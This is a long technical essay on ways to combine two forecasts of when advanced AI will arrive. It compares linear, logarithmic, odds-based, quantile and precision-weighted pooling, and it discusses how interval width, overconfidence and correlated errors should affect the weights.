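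The 30% is hard to estimate, because a reference class of past inventions seldom gives a probability for an intermediate goal. Davidson deliberately left out all evidence of this kind, including the achievements of AI systems, estimates of how much of the work researchers have done, and researchers' own opinions. He recognized that his method therefore gave too much probability to the years just after 2021, since AI systems were then still far from AGI. For readers who thought this ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, he suggested updating in advance as if those years had passed without AGI, which cut his probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of that fall comes from having fewer years left before 2036, not from a much lower chance in each remaining year.

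Large training runs can push a compute estimate both up and down. Their failure to produce the AI being forecast rules out low requirements, while the abilities of the systems they do produce can be a reason to doubt high ones. John Crox lowered the estimated requirement for the second reason.

Epoch AI's review contains a similar case. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median for the arrival of transformative AI from about 2052 to 2040, although two more years without it should, on their own, have moved the median slightly later. She had become more confident that developers could reach transformative AI by scaling up existing methods. She had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. That part of the revision changed the milestone, so a forecaster should leave it out when updating the weights.

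## How each combining rule treats a wide interval

The combined figures for A and B so far all come from averaging their probabilities, but other rules can give very different answers. With a 20% weight on A, averaging the probabilities gives a 10.4% chance of waiting more than 20 years. A logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of the probability densities, gives about 1.3% from the same estimates and weight.

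Statisticians have long argued about these rules. There were already enough methods to need a taxonomy when Genest and Zidek (1986) surveyed the field in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis*, discussed the conceptual and practical issues that should guide the choice of method. The main issue for timelines is how the estimates relate to each other, since each rule assumes a different relationship.

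The table applies five rules to A and B. Precision weighting sets its own weights, and the other rules use equal ones.

| Rule | What the forecaster averages | Median | 80% interval | Within 1 year | More than 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | | 20 years | 4 to 100 | 0.9% | 50% |
| B alone | | 5 years | 2.5 to 10 | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Precision weighting | Log medians, weighted by one over the variance | 6.2 years | 3.3 to 11.7 | 0.01% | 0.9% |
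| Logarithmic pool | Log densities | 6.2 years | 2.5 to 15.3 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Log odds of arrival by each date | 7.6 years | 2.9 to 17.5 | 0.4% | 7% |
| Quantile averaging | The log of each percentile | 10 years | 3.2 to 32 | 0.5% | 22% |
| Linear pool | Probabilities | 7.6 years | 2.8 to 58 | 0.5% | 25% |

The rules give nearly the same early end for the interval, and their medians differ by less than four years. But the highest probability they give for a wait longer than 20 years is 27 times the lowest.

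### The linear pool

Write F(t) for the chance of arrival within t years. The linear pool is:

F(t) = w × F_A(t) + (1 − w) × F_B(t)

This formula is right if one of the two models is correct and w is the probability that A is the correct one. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the rule on this ground for cases where nobody can tell which model is right. If the forecaster thinks both models may be wrong, they can add a third distribution with its own weight.

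Under this rule, a wide estimate keeps its tail. B has almost no probability left after 20 years, so beyond that point the pool's density is about half of A's. The pool's 90th percentile, 58 years, is therefore A's 80th percentile.

The pool's median, by contrast, is much closer to B's median than to A's, even though the weights are equal. Half the pool's probability has to lie on each side of its median, so the median is as many standard deviations below A's median as it is above B's. A is 2.3 times as wide as B on the log scale, so the pool's median is only 30% of the way from B's median to A's on that scale. A wide estimate therefore has less influence on the linear pool's median, even if the forecaster doesn't lower its weight.

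The main technical complaint about the linear pool is that it makes intervals too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan (*Combining Predictive Distributions*, 2011) proved that if forecasts are calibrated but not identical, their linear pool is overdispersed, meaning the truth falls near the middle of its distribution too often.

When calibrated forecasts are pooled with equal weights, the pool's 80% intervals contain the truth more than 80% of the time. Suppose the milestone arrives after ten years. That is A's 29th percentile and B's 90th, so it is about the 60th percentile of the equal pool, the average of the two. Over many calibrated forecasts, the truth falls equally often at every percentile. The pool's percentile is always an average of the others, so it falls near the middle more often, because the truth is seldom at the extreme of every forecast at once. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review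 of fifty years of work, lists this excess coverage among the rule's main shortcomings.

This doesn't undermine the argument from rival models. If only one of the two models is right, the other isn't calibrated, and the theorem about calibrated forecasts doesn't apply. The extra width is also useful when the individual forecasts are too narrow, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why the linear pool has done so well in practice. (Whether B is too narrow, and by how much, is a separate question.)

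Their remedy for unwanted width is to pass the pooled probability through a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β:

G(t) = Beta_{α,β}[w × F_A(t) + (1 − w) × F_B(t)]

Setting both parameters to 1 changes nothing, and setting both to 2 pushes probabilities away from one half. For A and B, setting both to 2 leaves the median at 7.6 years, narrows the 80% interval from 2.8–58 to 3.8–28 years, and lowers the chance of more than 20 years from 25% to 16%.

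*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the same formula to the chance that an event has not happened yet, so it can be used directly on timeline distributions. But the parameters have to come from past forecasts with known outcomes, which weather forecasters have plenty of. An AI forecaster who picked 2 without such data would be setting the width of the answer by personal judgment.

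Changing the weights from period to period doesn't work for a forecaster who trusts B about the next few years and A about the long run, because the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%. If B gets 80% of the weight for the first five years, 50% for years 5 to 20, and 20% after that, the pooled probabilities of the three periods are 43%, 43% and 40%, which add up to 126%. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) makes the general point that a weighted average is guaranteed to be a coherent set of probabilities only if each source has the same weight for every event. A forecaster who distrusts B's tail would do better to change B before pooling, for instance by giving it a longer tail.

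### Precision weighting

Precision weighting treats the estimates as measurements. Each estimate has a centre m (the log of its median) and a standard deviation s on the log scale, and its precision is 1/s². The combined centre and variance are:

m = (m_A/s_A² + m_B/s_B²) / (1/s_A² + 1/s_B²)

s² = 1 / (1/s_A² + 1/s_B²)

A's precision is 1/1.256², or 0.63, and B's is 1/0.541², or 3.42. A therefore gets 0.63/4.05 of the weight, or 16%. The combined median is 6.2 years, which is 16% of the way from 5 years to 20 years on a log scale.

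This rule is best for independent measurements of one quantity, if the errors follow a bell curve and the stated variances are right. *Conflations of Probability Distributions* gives the example of Planck's constant, for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collects independent results from several laboratories and combines them into one recommended value and error. A noisy result should count for less than a precise one, but it should still make the combined answer a little more certain.

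The combined interval for A and B is slightly narrower than B's, running from the median divided by 1.89 to the median multiplied by 1.89, compared with a factor of 2 for B. Adding A, whose median is four times as late as B's and whose upper end is a century, has therefore made the forecaster more certain. The variance formula doesn't contain the medians, so if A's median were 2,000 years instead of 20, with the same width in logs, the combined factor would still be 1.89. The formula has no check for a disagreement that large, which in a laboratory would lead people to look for a broken instrument.

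For bell curves, precision weighting is equivalent to multiplying the two densities and rescaling. Multiplying also requires an assumption about what the forecaster believed before seeing either estimate. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts with independent evidence who both put the probability of a claim at 25%. If they started at 50%, each found evidence of 3 to 1 against the claim, and together they should conclude 10%. If they started at 10%, each found evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, and their combined estimate should be 50%.

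The same issue arises with dates. The 6.2-year median is based on a starting belief spread evenly over the logarithm of the wait. If the starting belief is instead spread evenly over years, and both estimates already include it, the correct calculation divides it out once and gives a median of 4.9 years, which is earlier than the median of either estimate. Few forecasters could say which starting belief their sources used.

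Independence is also doubtful, because people who forecast AI read each other's work and use the same data. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* extends the bell-curve model to correlated sources and finds that the result is quite sensitive to the correlation.

### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities too, but raises each one to the power of its weight first:

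f(t) ∝ f_A(t)^w × f_B(t)^(1 − w)

The symbol ∝ means the result still has to be rescaled to sum to one. For two bell curves, the rule multiplies each precision by its weight. Equal weights halve both precisions, so their ratio stays the same and the median is again 6.2 years. But the total precision is half as large, so the interval is wider, at 2.5 to 15.3 years.

The difference is easiest to see when B is combined with an exact copy of itself. Precision weighting treats the copy as a second measurement and divides the standard deviation by √2. The logarithmic pool returns B unchanged, which is correct because a copy contains no new evidence. Dietrich and List therefore recommend geometric pooling (their name for the logarithmic pool) for people whose opinions rest on shared information, and multiplication for people whose information is private.

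A has 50% of the weight in the table but only 16% of the influence on the median, because a logarithmic pool also reduces an estimate's influence when its interval is wide. To put the median halfway between the two on a log scale, at 10 years, a forecaster would have to give A 84% of the weight. Someone who lowers A's weight because A is wide, and then uses a logarithmic pool, has therefore discounted it for width twice.

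Under this rule, a narrow estimate can also almost rule out an outcome by itself. The rule multiplies the densities, so the pooled density is small wherever either of them is tiny. The probability of a wait of more than 20 years is 50% under A and 0.5% under B, but only 5% in the pool.

The usual argument for the logarithmic pool is that people who agree on what a new piece of evidence means get the same answer whether they update their own distributions and then pool them, or pool first and then update the result. Genest shows in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the rule with this property.

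Years without AI's arrival are evidence of this kind, since everyone agrees that they rule out the dates that have passed. After five such years, the logarithmic pool of A and B has a median further wait of 3.8 years, whether the forecaster pools or updates first. The linear pool's median is 7.7 years because the forecaster has raised A's weight to 63%, while the weights in the logarithmic pool stay the same.

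It may be reasonable to keep trusting A and B equally if they are two people's readings of the same evidence. But if they are rival models, a forecaster who keeps the weights fixed is ignoring that B has just done worse than A.

### The geometric mean of odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. This rule averages the log odds of arrival by each date, which means multiplying the odds after raising them to the power of the weights:

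O(t) = O_A(t)^w × O_B(t)^(1 − w)

The odds of arrival within 20 years are 1 to 1 under A and about 192 to 1 under B. With equal weights, the combined odds are √192, or 13.8 to 1. That leaves a 7% chance of a longer wait, close to the logarithmic pool's 5%. The median is 7.6 years, the same as the linear pool's. Arrival by then has a 22% chance under A and a 78% chance under B, so the combined odds are 1 to 1.

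The geometric mean of odds is popular among forecasters who combine answers to yes-or-no questions, mainly because it responds to extreme probabilities. Averaging 10% with either 0.1% or one in a trillion gives about 5%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1% in the first case and one in three million in the second. If a forecaster had a good reason to answer one in a trillion rather than 0.1%, the plain average loses that information.

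A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated several experts who watch the same stream of evidence, each up to a different random moment, without knowing how far along they are. Experts who have seen more of the evidence tend to give more extreme forecasts, so a rule that responds to extremes should do well. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of the simulation's settings. The commenter adds that log odds or medians also did better than plain averages in data from the forecasting platform Metaculus on single yes-or-no questions.

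The essay itself replies that extreme probabilities don't always come from better evidence. Log odds have no limit, so one unreliable source can move their average by any amount. A single source has a limited effect on an average of probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1.

This reply seems the stronger of the two for A and B. B's 0.5% comes from the thin tail of a bell curve that someone fitted to a range of 2.5 to 10 years, not from evidence of 192 to 1 against a long wait. A rule that responds strongly to an extreme number will be misled when that number reflects a modelling convenience rather than extra knowledge.

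The geometric mean of odds also doesn't respect the addition of probabilities. Suppose a forecaster applies it to three separate periods:

| Period | A | B | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 5 years | 13% | 50% | 28% |
| 5 to 20 years | 37% | 49% | 43% |
| More than 20 years | 50% | 0.5% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 78% |

These probabilities sum to less than 80%. A forecaster can avoid this by applying the rule only to the chance of arrival by each date, as in the comparison of the five rules. This always gives a valid distribution, but the chance of arrival between 5 and 20 years is then 65% (93% minus 28%), compared with 43% when the rule is applied to that interval directly.

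Another commenter suggests rescaling the separate answers so that they add up to 100%. The essay's author objects that the probability of one event would then depend on which other events people had asked about.

This problem can't be fixed. Dietrich and List report a theorem from the early 1980s about rules that pool each event using only the probabilities given to that event, and that keep any opinion everyone shares. With more than two possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only such rule that always gives coherent probabilities. The geometric mean of odds also meets both conditions, so it must sometimes give incoherent probabilities. This doesn't affect a single yes-or-no question, but a timeline distribution covers many events at once.

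### Averaging quantiles

A forecaster can also average the dates at each probability, instead of the probabilities at each date. The combined median is then the average of the two medians, the combined 90th percentile is the average of the two 90th percentiles, and so on. On the log scale this means taking geometric means:

- 10th percentile: √(4 × 2.5) = 3.2 years
- median: √(20 × 5) = 10 years
- 90th percentile: √(100 × 10) = 32 years

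The result depends on the scale used for averaging. Averaging the same percentiles in plain years gives a median of 12.5 years, an interval of 3.3 to 55 years, and a 34% chance of more than 20 years instead of 22%.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) compares quantile averaging with the linear pool. The two results have the same mean, but the quantile average always has the lower variance. For A and B on the log scale, both rules give a mean equal to the log of 10 years, with a standard deviation of 0.90 for the quantile average and 1.19 for the linear pool. The linear pool's median is earlier than 10 years because its distribution is lopsided. The paper tested both rules on forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was overconfident and when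 it was underconfident.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, is much less favourable to quantile averaging. He tested the statistical accuracy of quantile averages using expert judgments from 49 studies. The test rejected their accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of the studies, and at the much stricter 0.1% level in 15. The quantile averages were the narrowest of the combinations he compared, which made them less accurate.

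The results aren't strictly contradictory, since a rule can beat an alternative in one survey and still give intervals that are too narrow in others. The kind of disagreement may also matter. Economists who forecast next year's inflation mostly share a view of how the economy works and differ in their central estimates, and averaging their percentiles removes some of the noise in those estimates. The difference between A and B is about what kind of process leads to advanced AI. Ten years is A's 29th percentile and B's 90th, so neither method supports it as a central estimate. Cooke's warning therefore seems more relevant here.

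With three or more estimates, a forecaster can take the median of the probabilities at each date, which protects against a single outlier. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median is better calibrated than the average when the experts are independent and well calibrated. With two estimates the median equals the average, so for A and B it gives the same result as the linear pool.

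### Doubling the width of Estimate A

Now suppose A becomes twice as wide on the log scale, with the same median, so that its 80% interval goes from 4–100 years to 0.8–500 years. The last two columns of the table show the probabilities before and after the change.

| Rule | New median | New 80% interval | Within 1 year | More than 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision weighting | 5.3 years | 2.7 to 10.5 | 0.01% → 0.08% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
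| Logarithmic pool | 5.3 years | 2.0 to 13.9 | 0.5% → 1.3% | 5% → 4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.4 years | 2.1 to 17.2 | 0.4% → 1.4% | 7% → 7% |
| Quantile averaging | 10 years | 1.4 to 71 | 0.5% → 6.6% | 22% → 32% |
| Linear pool | 6.4 years | 1.8 to 166 | 0.5% → 5.9% | 25% → 25% |

Under precision weighting, doubling A's standard deviation cuts its precision to a quarter and its share of the weight from 16% to about 4%. The combined estimate moves back towards B's, and the combined chance of a long wait falls, although A's hasn't changed.

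In the linear pool, A still supplies half of the probability, but a wider interval spreads that half further in both directions. The pool's 90th percentile rises from 58 years to 166, and its 10th falls from 2.8 years to 1.8. The chance of more than 20 years stays at 25% only because 20 years is A's median, so half of A lies beyond it at any width. The pool's median falls from 7.6 years to 6.4, away from A's 20 years, so by that measure A loses influence even in the linear pool.

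People who widen an outside view usually want to admit that the wait could be very long, but they can easily overlook that a lognormal widens equally on both sides. The new A also gives a 12% chance of arrival within a single year, which adds 6 percentage points to the linear pool's estimate for that year. The forecaster may not believe arrival is that likely so soon. If the added doubt is only about late dates, the forecaster should stretch only the late side of A before pooling.

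The rules disagree because they rest on different interpretations of a wide interval. Wide error bars from a laboratory mean that its instrument is imprecise, so it makes sense to rely on the better instrument. But a wide distribution from a model that may be right is a warning that the outcome itself could fall almost anywhere, and a forecaster who gives the model less weight because of that width is ignoring the warning.

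### Estimates that include "never"

So far A and B have given no probability to "never". Suppose A instead gives it 40%, as Seymour Fox's reference class did, and spreads the other 60% as before, while B gives it a very small probability or none. The combined probability of "never", with equal weights, is:

| B's probability of "never" | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Geometric mean of odds | Quantile averaging |
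| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 20.5% | 11% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 40% |
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 40% |

Precision weighting isn't in the table because it requires a finite variance, and a distribution with some probability at infinity doesn't have one.

The results of the geometric mean of odds and the logarithmic pool depend almost entirely on whether B gives "never" a probability of 1%, 0.01% or zero. Many trend models give "never" no probability simply because nobody included it as an outcome. Under these two rules, that omission overrides whatever probability A gives it. A forecaster who wants to use either rule should first estimate how probable "never" would be if B's method were taken seriously, and add that number to B. The estimate will be a guess, and the combined forecast will be very sensitive to it.

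Quantile averaging errs in the opposite direction, giving "never" A's full 40% however sure B is that the milestone will arrive. All of A's percentiles above the 60th are infinite, and the average of infinity and any finite number of years is infinite. The linear pool averages A's and B's probabilities of "never". It is the only one of these rules that handles "never" without special treatment, and small changes in B barely affect its result.

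### Matching the rule to the estimates

According to Gneiting and Ranjan, forecasters should ideally pool the information behind their forecasts rather than the forecasts themselves. They quote earlier researchers who thought this almost always impossible, because data are confidential or experts can't say where their opinions come from. It is more feasible for AI timelines, where many of the models and much of the data are public. A forecaster can sometimes start from A's reference class and update it on the trends that B uses, instead of averaging the two distributions. But the forecaster would again have to guess how probable those trends are under A.

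When pooling is the only option, A and B look most like rival models. B assumes that present trends lead to the milestone. If they do, A's long tail is mostly irrelevant, but if the milestone needs breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen, B's short interval is wrong. Averaging their probabilities therefore fits better than treating B as a more accurate measurement of the same thing. The fit isn't perfect, because a reference class doesn't really describe a mechanism that could be true or false. Its weight represents the chance that no model of current progress is a good guide.

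Other parts of the same forecast may need other rules. Two studies that measure hardware growth from separate data are close to independent, so precision weighting suits them if their error bars are believable. Several experts who have read the same papers and talked to each other are judging shared evidence, so a logarithmic pool suits them better, or a geometric mean of odds if the question is a single yes or no.

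A forecaster can therefore combine the measurements of growth first, run the result through the trend model to get B, and then average B's probabilities with A's. Pooling everything in one step would apply the same rule to every input. An equal-weight average of the probabilities from ten growth studies and one reference class would give the reference class a weight of 1/11 just because more people had studied growth.

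## How much a wide interval should reduce an estimate's weight

Precision weighting gave Estimate A 16% of the weight, and the other rules left the weight to the forecaster. Many people would give A a low weight under any rule, since a range of 4 to 100 years excludes so little. How low it should be depends mostly on whether the stated widths are right and how much A and B have in common.

### The case for a large discount

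The standard argument for a discount comes from a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, which *Forecast combinations* credits with popularising the idea of combining forecasts. They looked for the weighted average of two unbiased forecasts that has the smallest error variance. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, restate their formula, which for A and B is:

weight of A = (s_B² − ρ × s_A × s_B) / (s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ × s_A × s_B)

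Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes precision weighting.

Giving A 16% of the weight makes the combined forecast's error variance 16% lower than that of B alone, while equal weights make it 60% higher. So if the stated widths are right, a forecaster who splits the weight equally out of modesty would do better to ignore A.

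In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors should average a rough estimate of a charity's impact with a prior, meaning what they would expect before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the formula, which is the same precision weighting, with the prior as one of the two estimates.

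Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new estimate is 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted mean is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted mean is only 0.1. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments with adjusting towards a prior, but said that some quantities don't follow the bell curves this calculation assumes.

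Karnofsky's prior is an outside view and his estimate is a detailed calculation, so in the running example A is the prior and B is the estimate that needs adjusting. The formula still gives a wide prior little weight when the calculation is precise. But Karnofsky warns against using a weak prior as an excuse for taking rough estimates literally, because a rough estimate may itself have a very large error. That error includes whatever the calculation got wrong, so a forecaster can't determine its size from B's stated interval alone.

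He later defended a looser method, which he called cluster thinking, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. He recommends looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the weight of the uncertain ones, however extreme their conclusions. He calls such perspectives "sandboxed". Under this method, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

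Precision weighting doesn't limit how far a low-weight estimate can move the combined median. If A's median were 2,000 years instead of 20, with the same width on a log scale, the combined median would rise from 6.2 years to 12.8, even with A's weight at 16%. In a linear pool with the same weight, the combined median can't exceed 5.7 years, however late A's estimate is.

Karnofsky explicitly distinguishes robustness from precision, so a cluster thinker need not sandbox A just because its interval is wide. By robustness he means roughly how likely a conclusion is to survive more information or a better model. A reference class with a hundred members could give a wide interval that hardly changes when someone adds ten more, while a trend model could give a narrow interval that moves by a decade when someone corrects one input, as the growth error in Cotra's model shows.

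Karnofsky also expects outside views to outweigh highly uncertain inside views, so cluster thinking may be a better reason to limit B than to limit A. Cluster thinking offers less support for an outside view like the evolution anchor, which rests on one case. He recommends cluster thinking for making good decisions, which he distinguishes from forming correct beliefs, but a forecaster who needs a probability for each year also needs correct beliefs.

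### How often stated intervals contain the truth

Bates and Granger's formula requires the variance of the actual errors, which economists estimate from past forecasts. A forecaster who uses the stated widths of A and B instead is relying on the people who made those estimates to judge their own errors, which people are usually bad at.

Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, describe the usual experiment, in which researchers ask questions with numerical answers, such as the length of the Nile, and participants give a 90% interval for each. These intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, think people know they are unsure where the distribution should be, but don't know how to include that doubt in it.

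Experts do little better on hard questions. Over ten years, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from company executives for *Managerial Miscalibration*. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return 36% of the time. When markets were uncertain, the executives widened their intervals by lowering the bottom end, but their calibration was also worst then.

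If the errors follow a bell curve and the forecasts are unbiased, we can convert these hit rates into a correction for the standard deviation:

| Source of the intervals | Stated coverage | Actual coverage | True standard deviation / stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company executives | 80% | 36% | 2.7 |
| Participants in general-knowledge experiments | 90% | under 50% | over 2.4 |
| Studies cited by Kahneman and Tversky | 98% | under 75% | over 2.0 |

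The last row comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). As an exception, they mention that weather forecasters' intervals for the next day's temperature were about right, which they attribute to constant repetition and quick feedback.

Economic forecasters get some feedback too, but it doesn't help them much beyond the near future. The Irish Times' *professional forecasters cant forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968, in which forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reports that economic forecasters' stated uncertainty matches their errors up to a year ahead but not beyond. This finding covers forecasts from 1982 to 2022, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). Almost all AI timeline forecasts look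 more than a year ahead, beyond the range where these forecasters were well calibrated.

Suppose B's true spread is twice what its makers state, so its 80% interval would contain the truth about 48% of the time. Correcting for this raises A's precision weight from 16% to 43% and the combined median from 6.2 years to 9.0. The executives' error was larger, a factor of 2.7, and would give A a weight of 58%, because B's true spread would then exceed A's.

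This argument assumes that A's width is right. If both estimates are too narrow by the same factor, the weights don't change. And a wide interval can easily be too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to estimate the distances from New Delhi to Peking and from London to Tel Aviv, two distances that are about equal. People knew less about the first and gave much wider intervals for it, but those intervals still missed the true distance 28% of the time, against 15% for the second.

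There is still some reason to think B is more overconfident than A. Kahneman and Tversky list unstated assumptions among the causes of narrow intervals, as when an expert forecasts a firm's revenue assuming there will be no war or depression. B rests on the assumption that present trends will lead to the milestone. A good reference class already includes projects whose trends broke down, so it allows for some surprises nobody has listed. Doubling B's spread and leaving A's unchanged is nevertheless a judgment, and no study of AI forecasts supports that exact ratio.

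### Adding model error to both estimates

A more even-handed correction is to assume that both methods have errors that their intervals leave out. Medical researchers do something similar when they combine trials of the same drug. Each trial has sampling error, which its error bars measure, but the trials also differ in their patients, doses and procedures. In a random-effects meta-analysis, the researchers add a second variance, τ², to each trial's own variance. The weights are then proportional to:

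1 / (s² + τ²)

In medicine, τ often represents real differences in effect between trials. Here, A and B estimate the same date, so τ represents each method's tendency to give dates that are too early or too late.

If τ is 1 on the natural log scale, each method's own mistakes would throw its estimate off by a factor of 3.6 or less, in either direction, four times out of five. A's variance rises from 1.58 to 2.58 and B's from 0.29 to 1.29. A's weight becomes 33%, and the combined forecast has a median of 7.9 years and an 80% interval of 2.4 to 26 years. The added variance shifts weight toward A because it increases B's variance by a larger proportion. As τ grows, the weights approach 50% each.

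Researchers normally estimate τ from how much the trials disagree beyond their stated errors. The medians of A and B differ by 1.39 in logs, and independent errors of the stated sizes would typically produce a difference of 1.37. So their disagreement is no evidence of extra error. But the forecaster learns very little from this, because two estimates can agree by luck or because both leave out the same thing.

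Revisions of published models are a better guide, although there are few of them. Davidson's model, released in 2023, predicted full automation 17 years after its release, and John Crox's update cut that to about six. Even if part of that change was debatable, a τ of 1 doesn't look excessive compared with a revision by a factor of nearly three.

### Cooke's method of scoring experts

Roger Cooke, who found quantile averages too narrow, has a method that replaces these guesses with test results. The analyst asks the experts ten or more questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each answer. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the 95th.

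The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least as large a mismatch by chance. Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for ten quantities. If one true value falls below its interval, one falls above, and four fall in each of the two middle ranges, the expert scores about 0.83. If three fall below, three fall above, and two fall in each middle range, the score is about 0.002.

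A second score rewards narrow distributions, and the expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by this one. Cooke also sets the weight to zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds, while narrowness scores usually differ only by a small factor. So a narrow estimate gains weight only if its maker's intervals have been well calibrated.

This is the right order for A and B too, but nobody has the data to apply it. B's method might produce yearly forecasts of test scores or computing power, which would be easy to check. A's reference class can't be used to forecast next year's scores, and each method makes only one forecast of the milestone itself. Even if the milestone didn't arrive within five years, that would favour A by only 1.7 to 1. Judging B on short-term forecasts would also test it where experts tend to be best calibrated.

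A forecaster could instead test A's method on history by leaving one past technology out of the reference class and predicting its date from the others. That would show whether the class gives intervals of about the right width for its own members, but not whether AI belongs in the class.

### Correlated errors and negative weights

So far the errors of A and B have been independent. If they are positively correlated, A adds less new information, and the variance-minimising formula gives it less weight:

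| Correlation | Weight of A, stated widths | Combined median | Weight of A if B's true spread is double | Combined median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16% | 6.2 years | 43% | 9.0 years |
| 0.2 | 10% | 5.7 years | 41% | 8.8 years |
| 0.43 | 0% | 5.0 years | 37% | 8.4 years |
| 0.6 | −11% | 4.3 years | 32% | 7.8 years |
| 0.8 | −32% | 3.2 years | 15% | 6.1 years |

A's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals B's standard deviation divided by A's, which is 0.541/1.256, or 0.43. At higher correlations, A's weight is negative and the combined forecast is earlier than both estimates. This is because highly correlated forecasts usually miss on the same side. A is noisier, so it probably misses by more, and the truth probably lies beyond B, on the side away from A. When A's weight is negative, moving its median from 20 years to 40 would make the combined forecast even earlier.

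Few forecasters should act on this. With a correlation of 0.6, doubling B's spread changes A's weight from −11% to 32%, and nobody knows B's spread to within a factor of two. Nobody can measure the correlation either, because that would require a series of past errors from both methods. Radchenko and colleagues call the region of negative weights unstable for this reason, and note that economists usually set negative weights to zero.

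They also find that a lower limit other than zero sometimes works better. They tuned the limit to past data from the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters and improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. Timeline forecasters have no such data, so zero is the sensible lower limit for them.

The source of the correlation also matters. A war that stopped chip production would delay AI regardless of how anyone had forecast it. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) separates shocks like this from forecasters' own errors and shows that shared shocks don't affect the best weights.

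If we add a completely shared error with a standard deviation of 1 to A and B, their errors have a correlation of 0.55, but A's weight stays at 16%. The correlation doesn't push A's weight below zero because the shared error also makes the two standard deviations more alike. The combined interval widens from 3.3–11.7 years to 1.5–26 years. So a forecaster who worries about an error that would affect every method should widen the final interval but keep the weights the same.

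### Counting the same evidence twice

Two estimates' errors can also be correlated because the people who made one had read the other. Suppose B is the median answer of an expert panel whose members had already taken A into account correctly. The correlation between the two errors is then 0.43, and A's best weight is zero. Radchenko and colleagues give an equivalent example, in which one forecast is the other plus noise.

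A forecaster who combines A with this panel by precision weighting gets a median of 6.2 years and an interval slightly narrower than B's. The right answer is B's median of 5 years and B's interval, unchanged. Precision weighting raises the total influence of A's evidence from the 19% that the panel correctly gave it to 31%.

The same problem affects linear pools. If A already makes up 20% of the panel's distribution, and the forecaster then gives A another 20% weight in the pool, A makes up 36% of the result.

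An expert panel on AI timelines has very likely seen the best-known anchors, but a survey that asks only for dates can't show how much the anchors affected the answers. Asking each expert what date they would give without a particular anchor would help. Without that information, a forecaster should give less separate weight to an anchor the panel knows well than to one it has never considered. In a 2011 post, Karnofsky similarly gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

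### Why simple averages often win

Even with good records, economists have trouble beating equal weights. *Forecast combinations* reports that in M4, a large forecasting competition, a simple equal-weight combination came third for yearly data. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes Bates and Granger's weights as performing poorly in practice. Economists call this difficulty the forecast combination puzzle, because weights that are best in theory should do at least as well as equal ones.

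Estimation error is the usual explanation for why a simple average often beats estimated weights. Elliott and Liao took forecasts of American economic growth from 1968 to 2019 and formed all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had covered more than 40 of the same periods. When they tested the weights on new data, the simple average beat the estimated best weights in about half of the groups. Estimating weights for m forecasts from T past outcomes raises the expected error by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T. With three forecasts and 40 outcomes, that is about 5%, so the true best weights have to beat the average by more than that to be worth estimating.

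The economists in this survey had errors with similar variances, and every pair of errors was positively correlated. The true best weights for such a group are often close to equal. A's stated variance is more than five times B's, so equal weights could be a serious mistake here, even though timeline forecasters' lack of past outcomes seems to strengthen the case for them.

The table compares the choices under three assumptions about the errors. Each figure is the increase in expected squared error, on the log scale, compared with the best weight under that assumption.

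| Weight of A | Stated widths are right | B's true spread is double | Both have separate model error of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | 0% | 30% | 14% |
| 33% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| 50% | 89% | 2% | 12% |

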